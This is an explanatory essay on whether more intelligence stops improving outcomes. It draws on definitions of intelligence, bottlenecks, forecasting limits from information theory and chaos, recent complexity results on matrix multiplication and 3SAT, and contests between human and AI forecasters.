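# Does greater intelligence stop improving outcomes? The evidence from test scores, philosophy and research

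## What would it mean for intelligence to reach a limit?

Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when, if ever, more of it stops improving results. Some think that beyond a certain level, which able people may already have reached, extra intelligence makes little difference. Others expect minds far above the human level to do things that no person could. The dispute sharpened in 2026, when the economist Noah Smith pointed out on his blog, Noahpinion, that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old mathematical problem, while daily life and employment had barely changed.

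This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. "A limit on intelligence" can refer to at least four different claims, and people who argue about it often mean different things by "intelligence".

### Three meanings of intelligence

The most familiar meaning of intelligence is a test score. The intelligence quotient, or IQ, was originally a quotient. Testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Testers now compare people with a reference group and rescale the results to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, commonly, a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. On this scale, about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent above 130.

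An IQ of 130 is therefore more like a rank than a measurement of length. It places someone above roughly 98 in 100 of the reference group but doesn't measure how much reasoning that person can do. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that this makes IQ a poor measure for machines, some of which might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average, so far out that no population is large enough to give the score a meaning.

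The score rests on a statistical regularity. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Even mathematics and music showed a correlation of about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Spearman named the common factor behind such correlations g, for general. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a mental test. Its cause is still disputed. It may reflect a single underlying ability, or it may arise because every test draws on an overlapping sample of many small mental processes. Either way, g describes differences between people rather than a substance in the head that could fill up.

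Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to a person, a dog and a program. After comparing many expert definitions, they settled on "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," where an agent is anything that perceives and acts. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses their definition, alongside a later one that stresses adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources.

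Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence includes outcomes, so an agent that achieved no more of its goals in any setting would not count as more intelligent. Under this definition, greater intelligence could stop improving outcomes in particular settings, but not in all of them at once. The measure also has a maximum, because it derives from an ordering of agents with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, at the top. But no real computer could run AIXI, so we can infer little from this maximum about how much more intelligent than people the best machine anyone could build would be.

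In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues against measuring intelligence by achievement, because a program with unlimited practice data or enough built-in knowledge can reach any level at chess and remain useless at everything else. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks unknown to them in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

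Chollet offers this definition as useful for building tests, not as the only correct one. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, doubts that it covers everything people mean by "intelligence" and also found a technical flaw. Chollet's formula for the difficulty of a task divides one program length by another, and those lengths depend on the programming language. In Gurevich's example, changing the language moves the difficulty from 1/100 to almost 1, nearly the full range of the scale. This flaw doesn't affect the informal idea, which matters here because an efficiency, unlike a height, can have a natural maximum. Chollet has since suggested that people may be close to it. Skill could still rise after efficiency peaked, because experience accumulates.

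Arguments about intelligence go wrong when they switch between meanings of the word. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes this complaint about *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential book on machines that surpass people, and counts three different conceptions of intelligence in it. The sceptical side has the same problem, since a finding about people with high IQs does not automatically apply to machines that are good at reaching goals.

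### Returns to intelligence

Whatever the definition, the question about outcomes can be drawn as a curve, with the intelligence applied to a task on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis. The slope shows the returns to intelligence, or how much the result improves when intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. Economists have long asked about the returns to labor and land. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed that people should get used to asking the same question about intelligence.

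The shape of the curve depends on the units. Since IQ points reflect ranks, a tester could rescale the upper end and turn a curve that bends downward into a straight line without changing anything about the people. The units used for outcomes matter too. Suppose a planner gets each step right 99 percent of the time and improves to 99.9 percent. The share of correct steps rises by less than one percentage point, but the length of plan it can complete with a 90 percent chance of success grows about tenfold, from about 10 steps to about 105. A truly flat curve stays flat under any rescaling of the intelligence axis, but a claim that gains are shrinking needs a unit that means something on its own, such as money or computing power.

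### Four explanations of one plateau

In a hypothetical hospital, a hundred patients a year arrive with the same vague symptoms of fever, fatigue and weight loss. With a weak doctor, 50 recover. With an average doctor, 70 do, with a very good one, 78, and with the best diagnostician in the country, 80. This pattern is common, and a graph of it would show a plateau.

Intelligence itself may not be able to go much higher. In that case, the last two doctors get similar results because they are similarly intelligent, and nobody can train or build a better one. The curve has not flattened, because a more intelligent doctor would save more patients if such a doctor were possible. The hospital should hire more good doctors, or equip the ones it has, instead of searching for a more intelligent one.

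Alternatively, the task may have a best possible result. If twenty of the hundred patients arrive with organ damage that no treatment can reverse, then no doctor, however intelligent, can successfully treat more than 80. Finding the disease two years earlier would help, but that is a different task. The limit of 80 applies to treating these patients on this day with existing medicine.

If a hospital has only one scanner, twenty patients may get worse while they wait for it, even though their doctor knows exactly what to look for. The scanner is a bottleneck, which means a scarce input other than intelligence. Data, time, experiments or permission could also be the bottleneck. A second scanner would help more patients recover, even if average doctors used it.

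Finally, the twenty may have twenty different rare diseases, each harder to recognise than the one before. A better doctor would save an 81st patient, and a much better one would save an 82nd. These are diminishing returns in the strict sense, because each further step in intelligence improves the outcome less than the last. More intelligence is still the remedy, as long as the lives saved justify the cost. Diminishing returns also don't imply a ceiling, since a quantity that gains one unit with every doubling of effort grows more and more slowly but has no maximum.

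The explanations can also be true together, and one of them can produce another. The economist Benjamin Jones has worked out how a bottleneck creates diminishing returns. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks, all of which progress requires. Machines do a share γ of the tasks and people do the rest, and a laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between them as well as it can. Let C be the number of times more cost-effective machines are than people at the machine tasks. For one illustrative strength of the bottleneck (θ = −1 in Jones's notation), the formula for the speed of progress, compared with a laboratory that uses only people, reduces to

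speed-up = 1 / (γ/√C + 1 − γ)²

If machines do half the tasks and are four times as cost-effective as people, research runs about 1.8 times as fast. At a hundred times as cost-effective it runs 3.3 times as fast, and even infinitely capable machines would make it only 4 times as fast. When machines are just as cost-effective as people, a 1 percent improvement in them speeds up research by 0.5 percent. When they are a hundred times as cost-effective, the same improvement adds only 0.09 percent. An observer would see diminishing returns to machine intelligence, even though the machines do their half of the work extremely well. Research could speed up further if machines did a larger share of the tasks. If they did nine-tenths, the maximum speed-up would be 100 times instead of 4.

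Bottlenecks also differ from ceilings, such as physical laws, in that intelligence can sometimes remove them. Amodei lists several, including the speed at which cells grow, missing data and legal requirements for clinical trials, and expects many to limit progress severely at first and less so later. Particle physicists have more theories than their data can test. Cleverer physicists would have the same problem until somebody built a larger accelerator, but they might get it built sooner. Clever biologists might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. A measurement of returns therefore needs to specify a time span, since a curve that looks flat over one year may rise steeply over twenty.

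### A higher level, or more of the same

"More intelligence" can mean several things, though this report has so far treated it as one. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 discussion guide to Bostrom's book, compares thinkers to bakers, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. In the hospital, a second copy of the doctor shortens the queue. A doctor who thinks ten times as fast is valuable in an emergency, and one with perfect recall remembers a rare disease from a single old case report. None of these doctors has to reason better than their colleagues. A doctor with a higher level of intelligence would reach a diagnosis that no number of ordinary doctors would have reached, however long they had.

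In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He called a merely accelerated human mind "weak superhumanity" and thought that the strong kind would be profoundly different. The dog example is an intuition and proves nothing about minds above ours. Unlike dogs, people have language, writing and proof, which let slow thinkers build on one another's work. Whether any comparable gap remains above humans is an open question.

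Each kind of improvement has its own pattern of returns. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. The effect of a higher IQ is not obvious, according to the guide. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains a particular difficulty with using copies for research. Doubling the number of factories can at least double the output of goods, but a second team that writes the same paper as the first adds nothing, so extra researchers help only as far as the work can be split into different useful pieces.

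Because of these distinctions, a limit on the level of intelligence would matter less in practice. Smith takes seriously the idea that people are already near the top, but he still expects large gains from machines. They can multiply as fast as people build data centers, and they can take in readings from every sensor in a refinery and suggest hundreds of small improvements that no employee could have put together. Amodei also bases his forecast on millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, as well as on systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. If such a workforce cured a disease, no one could tell from the cure alone how much of the success was due to better reasoning.

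### Forecasts and the problem of causes

Forecasts of AI depend heavily on these curves. If intelligence is close to its maximum, further progress in AI will bring cheaper and faster thinking of a familiar kind. If bottlenecks are the main obstacle, large benefits may arrive only after laboratories, trials and laws have caught up. If returns only shrink, the outcome depends on how quickly the cost of each further step falls. The estimates are still very uncertain. In 49 percent of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), returns were high enough for AI to keep accelerating its own improvement.

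The hospital could settle its question in a few months by buying a scanner while keeping the same doctors, then changing the doctors while keeping the same scanner. Nobody can run such a trial on the past century of science, when the number of scientists, their schooling, their funding and the difficulty of the remaining problems all changed together. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* listed the usual explanations for an apparent slowdown in science: research is hard to scale up, people fail to recognise recent successes, the easy discoveries are gone, or bureaucracy has damaged the institutions. The commenter complained that each explanation fits the observed facts and seems obvious to somebody.

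Some evidence can, at least in principle, help show whether a lack of insight or something else is holding back discovery. Amodei suggests asking whether a discovery could have come years earlier with the knowledge of the time. Biologists knew of the bacterial immune mechanism called CRISPR from the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. To Amodei, both this delay and the fact that a few researchers make such discoveries repeatedly suggest that insight is scarce. The delay is fairly good evidence, but the repeated success is weaker because success also attracts money. James Watson and Francis Crick did further impressive work after they worked out the structure of DNA, but as another commenter on *Superintelligence 5* observed, by then they had the funding and freedom that come with a reputation for genius.

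## Which problems have a best possible answer that no intelligence can improve on?

Noughts and crosses has a best possible result, or hard ceiling. A child who has learned the right replies never loses, so two such children always draw, and even the most intelligent player imaginable could do no better against either of them. Chance can also set a ceiling. Against an opponent who picks rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die, every strategy wins a third of the time on average.

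Few important problems are this clear-cut. Outside games, the best achievable result usually depends on what the reasoner can observe, how much computation it can use and what actions it can take, and a change in any of these can change that result.

### Irreducible error

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability f that it will rain tomorrow, and the true probability, given everything the forecaster can observe, is p. A common way to score the forecast is by squared error, which is (1 − f)² if it rains and f² if it doesn't. On average this comes to

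expected squared error = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term (f − p)² is the forecaster's mistake, and it is zero when f equals p. The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain f, so no forecaster can reduce it. This irreducible error remains even for a perfect reasoner with the available information.

If an event has a probability of 0.7, a forecaster who always says 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. One who says 0.6 has an error of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster, who says 0.7, has an error of 0.21. Intelligence can therefore reduce the error by at most 0.04, and the forecaster who says 0.6 already achieves three quarters of that reduction.

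Part of this comes from the scoring rule, which squares the mistake, so halving the mistake always removes three quarters of the avoidable error. But a small difference in squared error can make a large difference in money. Suppose the chance of rain is 70 percent. A forecast of 60 percent has an expected squared error only 0.01 higher than a forecast of 70 percent. If a bookmaker's odds imply 60 percent, a gambler who also believes 60 percent has no reason to bet. A gambler who knows the chance is 70 percent, and who stakes a quarter of their money each time, would typically multiply it by almost nine over 100 such bets.

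The "true probability" also depends on the information available. If a new instrument sorted the 70 percent days into two equal groups, one with a 95 percent chance of rain and one with 45 percent, the irreducible error would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15, even though nobody had become better at reasoning.

Information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives a more general account. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Let Y be the thing to predict and X all the data the predictor has, background knowledge included. Then

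H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the data. I(X;Y) is the part that a perfect reasoner could remove by using the data, and H(Y|X) is the part that would remain. On the 70 percent days, the uncertainty starts at 0.88 bits. Data from the new instrument can remove 0.24 bits, which leaves 0.64.

No calculation on the data Y can increase I(X;Y), the information Y gives about an unknown X. If two number plates would produce identical blurred photographs, no software can tell from the photograph alone which car was there.

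Mastering a subject can also take a great deal of knowledge and yet barely improve a person's forecasts. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, then makes a biased coin whose chance of heads equals the share of heads in those tosses. An expert who recorded all the tosses knows the bias exactly. But the record nearly always shows between 40 and 60 heads, so the expert's forecast for the biased coin is rarely far from 50 percent. On average, knowing the bias removes only about 0.007 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about each toss. The expert's expected squared error is 0.2475, against 0.25 for a novice who says 50 percent every time. The scores are this close because the biased coin is almost unpredictable even to someone who knows the bias, but an observer who saw only the scores might conclude that expertise is an illusion or that the expert isn't very bright.

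None of this establishes how high the ceiling is for a real subject such as politics or medicine, because nobody knows the true probabilities there. Contests between human and AI forecasters can show who is closer to the ceiling, but not how far away either of them is.

### Chaos

Weather forecasters run into a different obstacle. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a certain size, the forecast stays useful for

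2 × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error) days

Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate halves the starting error about ten times, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and so adds about 20 days to the forecast. Adding 40 days requires measurements a million times more accurate. The formula sets no upper limit, but the returns diminish steeply, much like the returns to computing power in chess. These returns come from better measurement. A cleverer forecaster gains only by working out the starting state more accurately from the same instruments, or by using a better model of how the weather develops.

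The real atmosphere may be harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, then spread to larger scales. Each refinement of the measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first adds five days, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds ten days, however fine the measurements become. Lorenz's argument led to a conventional limit of about two weeks for forecasting the weather on a particular day.

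Useful forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics and polar regions now reach about ten days ahead. Emanuel (2020), replying to critics, restated an estimate by Zhang and colleagues that forecasters could gain at most another five days, even with a nearly perfect model and starting errors a tenth as large as today's. By the doubling formula, cutting starting errors tenfold would add 6.6 days, and a second tenfold cut would add another 6.6. In the atmosphere, the second cut would probably add little, because by then fast-growing errors in thunderstorms and other small-scale motions would dominate. The critics, Žagar and Szunyogh, objected to how the experiments handled errors in the weather models.

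Machine learning has since reopened the question. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts to reduce the errors made by GraphCast, an AI weather model. The adjusted forecasts were skilful at least 33 days ahead, but making the adjustments required knowing what the weather had turned out to be, which no forecaster can know in advance. The adjusted starting conditions also improved forecasts from another model, Pangu-Weather, but by less. Evidently some of the adjustment corrected real errors in the starting conditions, and some only compensated for GraphCast's own flaws.

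Experiments run inside AI weather models may also make the weather look more predictable than it is. This will happen if small disturbances die away in the model when they would grow in the real atmosphere. The full title of *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) raises the question of whether these are "features or bugs" of accurate AI weather models. A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), used a version of GraphCast with a grid spacing of one degree, or about 110 kilometers at the equator, so its findings apply only to large weather systems. Nobody has shown how to forecast a particular day a month ahead, but the two-week limit looks less secure for large-scale weather than it did a few years ago.

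### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A reasoner can have all the information it needs and still be unable to use it. An intercepted message of reasonable length, encrypted with a 128-bit key, usually contains enough information to identify the original, because only the right key turns it into readable text. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

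A cleverer method might not need to try them all. To show that there is a limit, someone has to prove a lower bound, meaning that every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, needs at least a certain amount of computation. Such proofs are rare. One from November 2026 concerns multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that modern AI and much scientific computing depend on.

The method taught in schools for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications of individual numbers. For centuries people assumed that nothing faster was possible, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that two-by-two matrices require eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven. Repeating his method on blocks of a larger matrix reduces the number of multiplications to about n^2.807. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57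 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* puts the total for two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices at about 1.07 billion multiplications with the school method and 282 million with Strassen's.

Later researchers lowered the exponent to 2.371339. The only known lower bound was 2, as Alman and Li (2026) note, because the input and the answer each contain about n² numbers. Many researchers conjectured that 2 was the true value.

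In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, produced by one of its AI models, that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. On November 24 it released another proof, showing that the exponent is at least 9/4. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) explains that, together, the results mean that for every exponent above 9/4, some algorithm achieves it on all sufficiently large matrices, while no algorithm does so for any exponent below 9/4.

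The October method relies on a fast way to multiply polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with ten coefficients each takes 100 products term by term, but 19 are enough if one evaluates both polynomials at 19 points, multiplies the values and reconstructs the answer from them. The method packs pieces of a matrix product into polynomial products to use this saving. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, re-proved the bound for every number system in which division works. They also proved that no combination of the method's ingredients could get below 9/4. OpenAI's argument didn't construct the algorithms explicitly, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit one.

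Amanov and colleagues' barrier applied to one set of tools, so a different approach might still have gone lower. The November proof ruled out a lower exponent by any approach, using an apparently unrelated task, checking whether a list contains any repeated item. Kasanmascheff outlines the argument in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. A network can check a list by sorting it and then comparing neighbors. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, the same mathematical identities would allow many of these networks to be compressed into one. Repeated compression would eventually produce a network smaller than the minimum the task requires, which is a contradiction. OpenAI also encoded the proof of the exponent in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step.

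A real limit therefore existed, and people hadn't reached it. Measured by the exponent, they had covered about 84 percent of the distance from the school method to the optimum. Slow progress by able people was poor evidence that the limit was close. Between 1990 and 2025 the record exponent fell only from about 2.3755 to 2.3713, which an observer could reasonably have taken as a sign that little improvement remained, but the limit was still 0.12 away.

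The gap matters less in practice than in theory. For matrices with a million rows, the difference between the old and new exponents amounts to roughly a factor of five if the two methods are otherwise equally efficient, which they may not be. Actual speed also depends on fixed overheads, memory access and hardware, according to IT之家. The lower bound covers only methods that use the four arithmetic operations to compute the product of arbitrary matrices exactly. A program that needs only an approximate answer, or that works with matrices that are mostly zeros, can often do much less work.

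For most problems, nobody can yet say how good the best possible answer is. The matrix paper contained another result, which the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams spotted while reading it. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, it is a proof that checking a list of length n for repeats requires at least n(log n)^a logic gates, for some positive constant a. That is only slightly more than n, but since the early 1970s researchers had been unable to prove, for general circuits and comparably simple problems, that the number of gates needed grows faster than the length of the input.

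### Problems too hard to solve exactly

Where proofs are missing, computer scientists rely on conjectures about how hard problems are. Many of these conjectures concern 3SAT, a puzzle made up of yes-or-no choices and a list of rules. Each rule, such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carl stays at home", involves three of the choices. The task is to find out whether any set of choices obeys every rule. With 300 choices there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Thousands of practical problems in scheduling, routing and design count as at least as hard as 3SAT because computer scientists can translate any 3SAT puzzle into them.

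In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3SAT with n choices grows at least as fast as 2^(εn), for some fixed ε above zero. Hundreds of papers built on it. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose running time has an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi said his first reaction was surprise, while Williams, long a public sceptic of the hypothesis, felt vindicated.

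Anthropic's algorithm changed very little for anyone with a 3SAT puzzle to solve. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a puzzle has to be before the algorithm overtakes the best older ones. For puzzles with as many rules as choices, and after several improvements to the algorithm, this happens at about 2⁴²⁰ rules, a number with 127 digits. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's could offer any gain on general 3SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ choices.

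Most of the theory survives too. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker conjecture from 1990 can replace the refuted one. The weaker conjecture rules out any algorithm that runs in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are not that fast. Many of the old results still hold under it, with only slightly smaller exponents.

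Experts have therefore misjudged limits in both directions. Strassen expected to need eight multiplications, but seven were enough, and many researchers relied on an exponential barrier that turned out to be false. Experts were too hopeful about the matrix exponent, which they expected to be 2 but is 2.25. If a presumed limit has lasted for decades, that is some evidence that it is real, but much weaker evidence than a proof.

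A proven limit on exact solutions may matter little to someone who needs only a good one. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route through 500 addresses, and it can put a limit on how much a perfect planner could save without finding that route. The shortest network of roads that connects all the addresses is easy to compute. Every round trip must be longer than that network, because dropping one leg of the trip leaves roads that still connect every address. If the network measures 88 kilometers and the current route is 100, no planner, however intelligent, can shorten the route by more than 12 percent. More precise versions of this calculation often narrow the gap to a percent or two.

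Real problems also tend to be easier than the theory's worst cases. Engineers routinely solve industrial versions of 3SAT with millions of choices, because these have a structure that programs can exploit. Rough answers can also be easy to find. Setting every choice in a 3SAT puzzle by tossing a coin satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average, since a rule about three different choices fails in only one of eight cases. But Brunner and colleagues show that if the 1990 conjecture is true, getting arbitrarily close to the best possible score takes nearly exponential time on some puzzles.

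### Prediction and control

People can sometimes control a system whose behavior they can't predict far ahead. When a meter-long pole stands upright on its end, any tilt doubles roughly every fifth of a second. Predicting which way the pole will be leaning after ten seconds would require knowing its starting angle to about one part in 10¹⁶, which no one can do. Yet plenty of people can balance a pole on one hand for ten seconds, because they only need to see which way it is leaning now and move the hand a little.

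Control of this kind uses many rough measurements along the way instead of one very precise measurement at the start. Engineers have proved that if a system's errors double in every interval, a controller must receive more than one bit of information per interval, on average, to hold it steady. For the pole, that is about six bits a second, far less than the eye supplies. Sensitivity to small disturbances can even help, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later.

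An agent can get around a limit on prediction in other ways. It can choose a course that depends less on the unpredictable part, as a pilot does by flying around a storm instead of guessing how the air inside will move. It can gather new data to lower the irreducible error, as the rain instrument did. Or it can change the system, as a town does when it raises its river banks because it can't forecast floods a month ahead. So even a long list of tasks with ceilings doesn't establish a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve overall, because a mind that can't improve on one task can often find another that serves the same purpose.

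This reply has limits too, because control takes resources as well as understanding. A forecaster who understood hurricanes perfectly still couldn't steer one without a way to deliver enough energy in the right place. In the board game Go, a weaker player who starts with enough extra stones will beat even a perfect opponent, so superior resources can outweigh any advantage in skill as long as the rules are fixed. Outside a game, an intelligent agent can try to acquire more resources, but that takes time and often other people's consent. Some decisions also allow no correction. A patient who must choose today between two irreversible operations gets one attempt, with the information available today, so the limit on prediction also limits the outcome.

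## Are people already close to the best possible reasoning?

Some tasks have ceilings, but people could be close to them or far below. In March 2026 François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, suggested on social media that people may be close. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he compared raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" and rejected the idea that it can keep growing like a tower. Polishing a lumpy ball makes it roll much better, but more polishing changes little once the ball is almost a sphere.

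Chollet conceded that clever people are not quite at the optimum, and that machines will also be faster and have unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools such as notebooks and computers. That could be false even if he is right that people learn almost as efficiently as possible.

Nobody has measured how close people come to the best possible reasoning. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* identifies that optimum with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that weighs every computer program that could have produced the data and favors the shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full, so nobody can give it the same puzzles as a person and compare the results.

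The value of a little extra roundness also depends on what the ball is for. Smith describes the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines. If one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimeter high. A bathroom mirror is already very smooth, but it would be useless in those machines.

### Lunch, elections and leaders

Smith raised a similar possibility about a year before Chollet. He suggested that people may be extremely specialised in finding patterns in sparse data, combining them into judgement and putting them into words, and may be near the theoretical maximum at those tasks. This would explain why AI had become much better at mathematics and coding while conversation with a chatbot didn't seem much more intelligent. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman when discussing mathematics but like a fairly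 smart ordinary person when discussing where to get lunch.

The lunch example is weaker than it looks because good advice about lunch depends mostly on the asker's tastes, which Tao doesn't know. The asker may also be unable to tell excellent advice from good advice, in which case a chatbot could keep improving without seeming any cleverer.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable version of the claim. They think that in many areas even the best possible reasoner would make many errors, and that people are already close to that limit. On this view, chess, where AI is far better than people, is an exception. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

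In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that if extreme intelligence gave a large advantage in long-term strategy, the most intelligent people would probably run governments and big companies. Leaders are usually capable, but few of them could have been outstanding scientists. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that, above some threshold, more reasoning power doesn't help with long-term planning in a chaotic world.

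But voters and boards also choose leaders for their charm, connections and stamina, and a leader can hire people who are more intelligent. The pattern would look the same if intelligence were very valuable but easy to hire. The pattern also covers only the range of human ability, so it can't show what a much more capable planner would achieve.

### Brains, notebooks and patterns

The way the brain evolved is a reason to doubt that people are near the best possible reasoning. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more offspring, and a better brain has drawbacks. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest, or around 20 watts. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a brain that takes longer to grow means more years of dependence on adults. Selection would stop improving the brain once the drawbacks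 of further improvement outweighed the benefits for reproduction, and that point could be far below what physics allows. A large data center can draw millions of times as much power as a brain, and childbirth doesn't limit its size.

Nick Bostrom thinks people are more likely to be near the minimum intelligence that a technological civilisation requires than near the maximum that biology permits. His reason is that they built such a civilisation soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became capable of it.

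Evolution sometimes reaches physical limits. A rod cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. But selection has had more than 500 million years to improve eyes and very little time to improve abstract reasoning. A stronger reply is that limits on energy and size restrict memory and speed more obviously than they restrict the efficiency of learning, and Chollet already accepts that machines have an advantage in both memory and speed. The dispute then depends on whether tools can make up for people's limited memory and speed.

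Towell thinks they can't. A notebook stores information, but a person still has to think about it a few items at a time. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, yet may never notice a pattern that involves all 500 at once. Suppose 500 switches are set at random, and a lamp is on if an odd number of them are up and off otherwise. Knowing the positions of any 499 switches then gives no clue about whether the lamp is on.

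This example also shows how people get around the restriction, because the rule for the lamp fits into one sentence. People can handle a pattern of any size if it has a short description. They have trouble with patterns that involve many variables and can't be shortened much. Smith calls these patterns "cloud laws" and gives human language as an example. Linguists spent decades looking for simple principles behind it and made little progress, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone fully understanding how. If economies or turbulent air follow similar laws, AI could predict and control things that no group of people could, even if it never became better at the kinds of thinking people do well.

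Towell's main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its parts. The shape depends on thousands of interactions at once, and people had failed for decades to find a general method for predicting it. AlphaFold supports the point about memory but doesn't show more efficient learning, since it trained on the huge collection of protein structures that laboratories had already determined. A defender of Chollet can also point out that AlphaFold is a tool that people made.

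Towell also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. He concludes that human minds must be poor at the kinds of problem our ancestors never faced. This goes too far, because nearly all the problems in the theorem's average are patternless noise. The theorem still allows one method to be better than another at every real-world problem.

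### Forecasting contests

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction can be compared with many results from 2026. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants in this seasonal contest estimate the chances of events in the following months, such as the spread of a hantavirus outbreak or the price of oil. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the previous cup and an AI came third. Jeffrey Liang built the winning program in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

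The cup tests the prediction only loosely. It has about fifty questions, so luck affects the results a lot. The entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions cover only about the next four months.

Metaculus, the company behind the cup, runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome to the bots' probability for it. If the professionals gave that outcome 61 percent and the bots gave it 50 percent, the professionals lead by 20 points.

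That was the average gap per question in the second quarter of 2025. It fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a further fall to 0.26 points in the summer, which is like the difference between 50 percent and 50.13 percent. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

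A tie could mean that both teams have reached the same ceiling, or that the bots are briefly level with people before overtaking them. The second happened in chess. Leading grandmasters drew matches against computers in 2002 and 2003, but by 2006 the world champion was losing, and soon no person had a realistic chance.

The spread of the scores is some evidence against a shared ceiling. Two perfect reasoners with the same information would give the same forecast for every question, so the gap between their scores would be zero every time, not just on average. In spring 2026 the average gap had a margin of error of about 3.6 points over 99 questions, which implies that the gap on a single question typically varied by around 18 points, as if one team had forecast 60 percent and the other 50. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger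 margins. Either at least one team was making mistakes, or each had information that the other lacked. In both cases, someone who combined the best of the two could probably have done better than either.

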